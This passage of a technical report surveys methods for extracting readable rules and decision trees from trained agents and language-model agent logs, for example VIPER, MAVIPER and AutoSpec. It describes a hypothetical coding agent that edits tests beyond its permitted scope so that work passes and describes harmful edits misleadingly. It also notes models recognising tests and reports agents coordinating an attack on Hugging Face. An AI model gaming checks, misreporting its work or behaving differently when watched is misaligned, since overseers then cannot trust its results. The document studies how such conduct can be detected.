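3. The ILP system learns additions to the model that exclude the bad run and still allow the good one.
4. The engineer adds one of these to the model, and the model checker searches again.

The learning task in the third step has this general form:

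```
B ∧ H ⊨ O⁺     and     B ∧ H ⊭ O⁻
```

Together, the existing model B and the addition to be learned, H, must account for the good run O⁺ but not for the bad run O⁻. In the Krust approach, the designers have to supply examples of the behaviour they want. Here the model checker supplies the examples, but the designers have to supply the property.

A single addition may exclude one bad run and leave others, so the loop repeats until the model checker finds none. Alrajeh and colleagues applied the loop to software requirements, to find detailed rules for a program's operations that would guarantee its overall goals. They report a proof that, for this task, the loop ends with a complete set of rules. The published summary does not include measurements of how long the loop takes or how large a model it can handle.

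If the loop were applied to the bucket, it would start from the property that players go home only when the bucket has just run out. The model checker might find a run in which the bucket runs out while the player is chasing the ball, the ball leaves the area, and the player then goes home late. The ILP system could exclude this run by adding a rule that forbids late returns. The property would then hold, but a player that missed its chance to go home would stay where it was until the bucket ran out again, and could drift further out of position. The group instead removed the bucket, and with it the property that the model checker would have been checking. The loop could not have produced this solution, because Alrajeh and colleagues consider only corrections that add something to the model.

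## Does the approach carry over to trained policies and language-model agents?

The Leuven group could repair its players by removing the bucket because the bucket was a piece of hand-written code. Many agents today have no such code. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and adjusts a neural network until the network earns a high reward. The trained network is the agent's policy, which maps situations to actions. It may consist of millions of numbers, none of which represents a rule such as "go home when the bucket is empty".

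This changes the last two steps of the Leuven loop. Designers who read a tree learned from such an agent have no design document to compare it with, because they wrote down only the reward, which describes good results but not how to achieve them. To fix a fault, they have to retrain the network, which may change behaviour they were happy with, or replace it with something they can edit.

### Copying a network into a tree

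Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose to replace the network. Their algorithm, VIPER, copies a trained network into a decision tree in repeated rounds:

1. Let the current policy play some games and record the situations it gets into. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in all later ones.
2. Look up what the network would do in each of these situations, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
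3. Draw a new sample from the data, in which situations where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard learner for tables.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the network avoids. If the network always keeps its paddle under the ball, its own games contain no examples of recovering from the far side of the screen.

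The weight in the third step is

```
weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)   over all actions a
```

Q(s, a) is the average total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the network. V(s) is the same total when the network also chooses the first action. VIPER weights each situation by the difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a). For example, a soccer player in front of an open goal might expect 10 points if it shoots and 2 if it makes the worst choice, which gives a weight of 8. In midfield, the best choice might be worth 5 and the worst 4.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. VIPER then samples the open-goal situation 80 times as often as the midfield one.

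To justify the weights, Bastani and colleagues construct a game in which choosing a policy by plain accuracy gives the wrong one. One policy agrees with the expert on all of its steps except the one where the expert turns off to collect the prize, so that policy earns nothing. Another agrees on only one of its steps but still earns almost the full prize. The leaf accuracies of the KULRoT trees have the same weakness, since they give a snapshot of a player looking for the ball the same weight as one of a player about to shoot.

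The paper also proves that learning with these weights gives a reward close to the network's if the weighted errors are small. The proof assumes mathematical properties that tree learners lack, so it motivates VIPER but does not guarantee its results. The trees did well in the experiments.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward, tree and network | What the researchers proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
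| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 (the maximum) | How far each of five situations can change before the action might |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 and 250 (the maximum) | It never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 and 200 (the maximum) | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a simplified model |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

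Without the weights, a tree copying the Atari network needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score. Analysing the smaller tree took less than three seconds for each of the five situations. A leading tool for neural networks, applied to a comparable network, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### A proof covers only the tree

In simplified Pong, the ball bounces off the walls and the player moves a paddle to keep the ball from getting past. The 31-node tree scored the maximum in 50 test games. The researchers then used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of equations and conditions, to look for any permitted starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen. When the ball started there, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

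The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. This kind of repair to the tree was not possible with the network. It came from a search of all starting positions, which a log of 50 games could not replace.

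In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues add that the original network did not lose from this position, and that they had no way of knowing whether it lost from others. The solver had found a fault in the tree, which is a copy of the network, and its later proof also applies only to the tree. That proof covers the designers' agent if the tree controls the paddle and the model of the game is correct. If the network stays in control and the tree is used only to describe it, the designers have no proof about their agent, because the network may behave differently from the tree in the situations that matter.

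The pole-balancing task shows a different gap, between the reward and what designers want. The researchers wanted a stable controller, meaning one that would bring the cart and pole back to rest. The network and the tree both earned the maximum reward, which required only that the pole not fall too far, but neither was stable. The researchers obtained a stable tree by copying a different controller that was designed to be stable. A controller can therefore earn a perfect score and still fail in a way that its designers would notice as soon as somebody described its behaviour to them.

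### Trees for a team

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to several agents. Its simpler algorithm, IVIPER, copies one agent at a time while networks still control all the others. MAVIPER grows the trees of a whole team together, one level at a time. Before choosing the next question in one agent's tree, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do. It then discards situations in which too few of the agents would act correctly, since one correct action is of little use if the teammates get theirs wrong. It also weights situations differently, by averaging the harm from an agent's worst mistake over everything the other agents might do.

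In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets while an adversary tried to reach the real one without knowing which it was. With IVIPER, both defenders' trees relied mostly on the position of the real target. Each tree was reasonable by itself, but together the defenders tended to leave the other target open, which could also reveal the real target to the adversary. With MAVIPER, each defender mostly watched a different target. Against a range of opponents, the IVIPER defenders succeeded in 33% of games and the MAVIPER defenders in 77%.

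Each defender leaves the second target to the other, just as two soccer players can both follow the rule and both leave the ball to the other. Reading the IVIPER trees separately would not reveal the problem, but a reader who compared them might notice that neither defender was watching that target.

Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of six so that people could read them. At that depth, a single agent with a MAVIPER tree reached at least 75% of the network's performance in all three test environments. They measured performance in the game, not how often the tree and the network agreed, because they intended to deploy the trees. Someone checking the network needs to measure agreement instead, because a tree that plays better than the network describes it as poorly as one that plays worse.

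### Trees and logical rules since 2025

Recent results suggest that it is still difficult to choose between a small tree and one that copies the trained policy well. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees of limited size on ten tasks, four of which are shown below.

| Task | Average reward of the network | Average reward of the tree |
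|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree for the half-cheetah earned 56% of the network's reward, while VIPER's reached 96% in 2018. The comparison is loose because the networks were different, but VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes, while the newer trees had a maximum size of 1,024. If the difference between the spacecraft tree's result and its network's is not due to chance, the tree must be landing the craft differently, so a designer who read it would learn little about the network's faults, even though the result looks like a success.

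*SPOT* (2025) avoids the copying problem by training the tree directly, without a network to imitate. Because the tree is the agent, it describes the agent's policy exactly, and any proof about the tree applies to the agent. Designers still have to read the tree and decide whether the policy matches their intentions.

Tree size is a particular problem for readers when several agents have to coordinate. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copies each agent's network into its own tree, using 100,000 recorded choices with 50 features each. A tree has about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A verification program can work through trees of this size, but they are too large for designers to read leaf by leaf, as they could with KULRoT's six leaves. The paper measures faithfulness as the share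 of 20,000 new situations in which tree and network choose the same action. This is the right kind of test for a description, but it gives no extra weight to rare, decisive situations.

All these trees test columns of numbers. Two projects from 2026 return to logic. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) extracts Prolog rules from trained policies. It also makes a comparison that the soccer experiments lacked. In a puzzle where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, it runs the same table-based tree learners twice, once with relations between the agent and the objects and once with absolute coordinates. Only the vocabulary changes, so any difference in the results must come from that and not from the learner.

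The closest modern relative of the Leuven method comes from Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. They record what trained agents do, translate each situation into logical facts, and use an ILP system called ILASP to find a short set of rules that accounts for the actions. One of their tests has two robots in a simulated warehouse, which must fetch requested shelves and can see three cells in every direction. Here is one of the learned rules, rewritten in Prolog style:

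```
forward :- ego(n), good_shelf(north, Distance), Distance =< 1.
```

The robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. This rule is as easy to read as a KULRoT leaf, and it uses a variable.

To measure how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues define an activation rate for each action, which is how often the rules allowed the action when the agent took it. For the warehouse robots, the rate for the whole set of rules rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the rules account for less than a third of what the robots did. The paper defines the rate for a whole set as a sum over the actions, so the rate for a typical action may be lower still.

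Part of the reason may be that the vocabulary includes the robot's load and the positions of nearby shelves, robots and goals, but not the direction the robot is facing. If "north" means north on the map rather than straight ahead, the rule above makes sense only for a robot already facing north. As with the soccer players, regular behaviour can look irregular when the vocabulary lacks a relevant fact.

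A high activation rate would not be enough either, because a rule that allowed `forward` in every situation would score 100% for that action. The check must also measure how often the rules allow an action that the agent does not take. A tree's leaf accuracies show this automatically.

Another of their measures could help with the problem of retraining. The semantic distance between two sets of rules compares the actions that each allows in the same situation:

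```
distance = 1 − (number of actions both allow / number of actions either allows)
```

If the old rules allow `forward` and `load` and the new ones allow only `forward`, the distance is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The average distance over many situations shows how much a policy changed during training. Computing the distance separately for each action could show designers that retraining to correct one action had altered another, as the bucket repair altered what KULRoT players did when they could not see the ball. Veronese and colleagues use their measures to study how agents learn and coordinate. In the printed examples, they judge that the rules look sensible without comparing them with a separately stated intention.

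### Rules from the logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, usually by calling tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Its designers do write instructions, but the model may follow them only partly, and the user adds a different request each time. The agent's situation is also harder to describe than a soccer player's, whose beliefs fit into a few dozen facts, because the agent's next action may depend on anything in a long conversation.

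*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the one clear use of ILP on such logs. It starts with expert-written safety rules meant to block dangerous actions, and with logs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Where the rules and labels disagree, ILASP looks for the conditions that best separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. AutoSpec turns these conditions into possible rule changes, tests each change on the labelled logs, keeps the best, and repeats the process.

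In their running example, the first rule flags every script that makes a network call. This wrongly flags nine safe scripts that only install software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses one script that steals a password or similar credential, because the script reaches the network in a way that the condition does not detect. AutoSpec adds a second rule for it. In Prolog style, the result is:

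```
unsafe :- net_call, not(is_pkg_mgr).
unsafe :- reads_credentials, external_host.
```

The meaning of the second rule is unclear. The paper's definition requires both conditions to hold at the same step of the log, but the explanation of the example has them holding at different steps. An agent can read a credential in one step and contact an outside host in the next, so a rule that checks each step separately could miss the theft.

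The data were 191 logs of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. The code logs were short, averaging 1.4 events each. The researchers report that the F-measure, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 70% to 98% for code and from 49% to 93% for the robots. They describe these as results on logs not used for learning, but the robot counts include all 52 unsafe logs in that data set, so at least some of those had probably been used for learning too. A separate test, in which the system learned from 70% of the logs and the researchers tested it on the rest, is probably a better guide to performance on new logs. It gave 96% for code and 84% for the robots.

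Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.45 for the explanations from a language model that classified the same logs. But they were not asked to find a bad rule, and the experiments with capture-the-flag specifications suggest that people can be confident about rules they have misunderstood.

AutoSpec's rules also differ from the Leuven group's trees because they describe what people consider unsafe. This makes them closer to a specification than to a description of the agent. A monitor could use them to decide which actions to block, but designers could not learn from them when the agent tends to take those actions.

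Other projects let a language model propose the rules. *VEPA* (2026) uses one to suggest safety rules from logs because the logs are written in ordinary language and must first be translated into general concepts. Fixed programs then check each rule's form and replay earlier cases to see whether a rule that corrects a new failure breaks something that worked before. *RIMRULE* (2026) derives a candidate rule from each failed run of a tool-using agent, then selects a compact set and gives it to the agent as guidance.

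*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) comes closer to describing what agents do. It uses process mining, which reconstructs a workflow from event records. In one example, a coordinating agent consults two checking agents and then decides whether to grant access. The analysis recovers this workflow from the logs and groups the final answers by similarity. Of 98 answers, 58 fell into a group labelled "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted", 37 were apologies and refusals, and three were not grouped with any others. There were no known correct answers to compare these with, so a user looked at the groups and picked the group of 58 as the desired one.

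This is validation in the Leuven sense, since the user decided what was right after seeing a description of the behaviour. Such a decision can easily go wrong. Here, the label literally means that the agent admits somebody who is unauthorized but trusted, but a user might approve it while thinking of a stricter rule that requires a person to be both authorized and trusted. The label came from a language model that had read only three of the group's answers.

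Nobody appears to have published a direct equivalent of the soccer experiment for language-model agents, where ILP would describe an agent's choices from its logs and the designers would compare that description with their intentions. An invented example can show what such an experiment might look like.

### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose a company runs an agent that repairs software. A user reports that some tests fail and names the files the agent may change. Tests are small programs that check whether the software works, so the agent could make the failures disappear by changing the tests instead of fixing the software. The designers want it to edit tests only when the user has asked it to.

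Each time the agent uses a tool, the system writes a snapshot:

```
tests_failing(2).
failed_fixes(3).
file_in_scope('src/dates.py').
tool(edit, 'tests/test_dates.py').
```

Two tests are failing, three attempts to fix them have not worked, and the agent is now editing a test file although the user named only `src/dates.py`. Including the scope is essential, because the designers' intention depends on what each user asked for. The background knowledge translates tool calls into named actions:

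```
action(edit_test)   :- tool(edit, File), test_file(File).
action(edit_source) :- tool(edit, File), not(test_file(File)).
```

From 500 edits made while tests were failing, Tilde might learn this tree:

```
failed_fixes(N), N >= 3 ?
+--yes: edit_test    [31 / 46]
+--no:  edit_source  [440 / 454]
```

The first leaf shows something the designers may not have known, that after three failed attempts the agent usually turns to the tests. Some of these edits may be legitimate, so they list the ones outside the scope:

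```
action(edit_test), tool(edit, File), not(file_in_scope(File))
```

The first leaf contains 31 edits to test files and the second contains 14 as exceptions, for a total of 45. If the query succeeds for 33 of those edits, the designers have 33 cases that break their requirement and a good idea of when such cases occur.

This case differs most from the bucket in how the designers can repair it. The number 3 appears only in the tree, not in the agent, so nobody can change it to 300. The designers could add an instruction, train the model further, or have the surrounding software refuse edits outside the scope. Refusing the edits is the most reliable way to stop this action, but the agent might then do something else they don't want, such as disabling the failing tests in a settings file. They would therefore have to collect new logs and learn a new tree with names for such actions. The logs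 should come from real use as far as possible, since language models can often recognise when they are being tested.

The tree may also remain much less accurate than KULRoT's second tree even with a good vocabulary. A language model may choose different actions after reading exactly the same text. The snapshot keeps only four facts from a conversation that may run to many pages, and anything it leaves out could have influenced the choice.

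### When another model supplies the facts

A short program can establish every fact in this snapshot by counting failures or comparing file names. AutoSpec's conditions are program functions of the same kind. But the designers probably care mainly about whether an edit weakens a test. Correcting an outdated test and deleting the line that detects the fault both count as `edit_test`, and file names can't distinguish them, so somebody has to read each edit. With thousands of logs, the reader will usually be another language model, whose errors become part of the data.

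Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits to tests weaken a test. A labelling model that recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so the fact `weakens_test` is true in only 27% of the snapshots labelled with it. Designers who read a tree learned from these labels may learn more about which edits the model mislabels than about what the agent does.

Consistent labelling errors are worse than scattered ones. If the agent describes each edit as "updating an outdated test" and the labelling model relies on that description, it will give harmful edits the harmless label. The tree will then fit these labels accurately and match the design. The same problem arose with the soccer player who ran to the wrong place and was counted as having moved to the ball, but here the false account may come from the agent under examination. The designers should therefore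 label a random sample of edits by hand, without reading the agent's explanations, and compare their labels with the model's for each leaf.

Investigators already rely on models to read logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days that three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI after its agents had coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. In a thread archived by The Code, an investigator said that AI models had helped to examine the records and that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from them. The investigator added that the team had gained a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning on some important points. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts examined were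 spoofed, so anyone learning rules from such logs first has to establish which are genuine.
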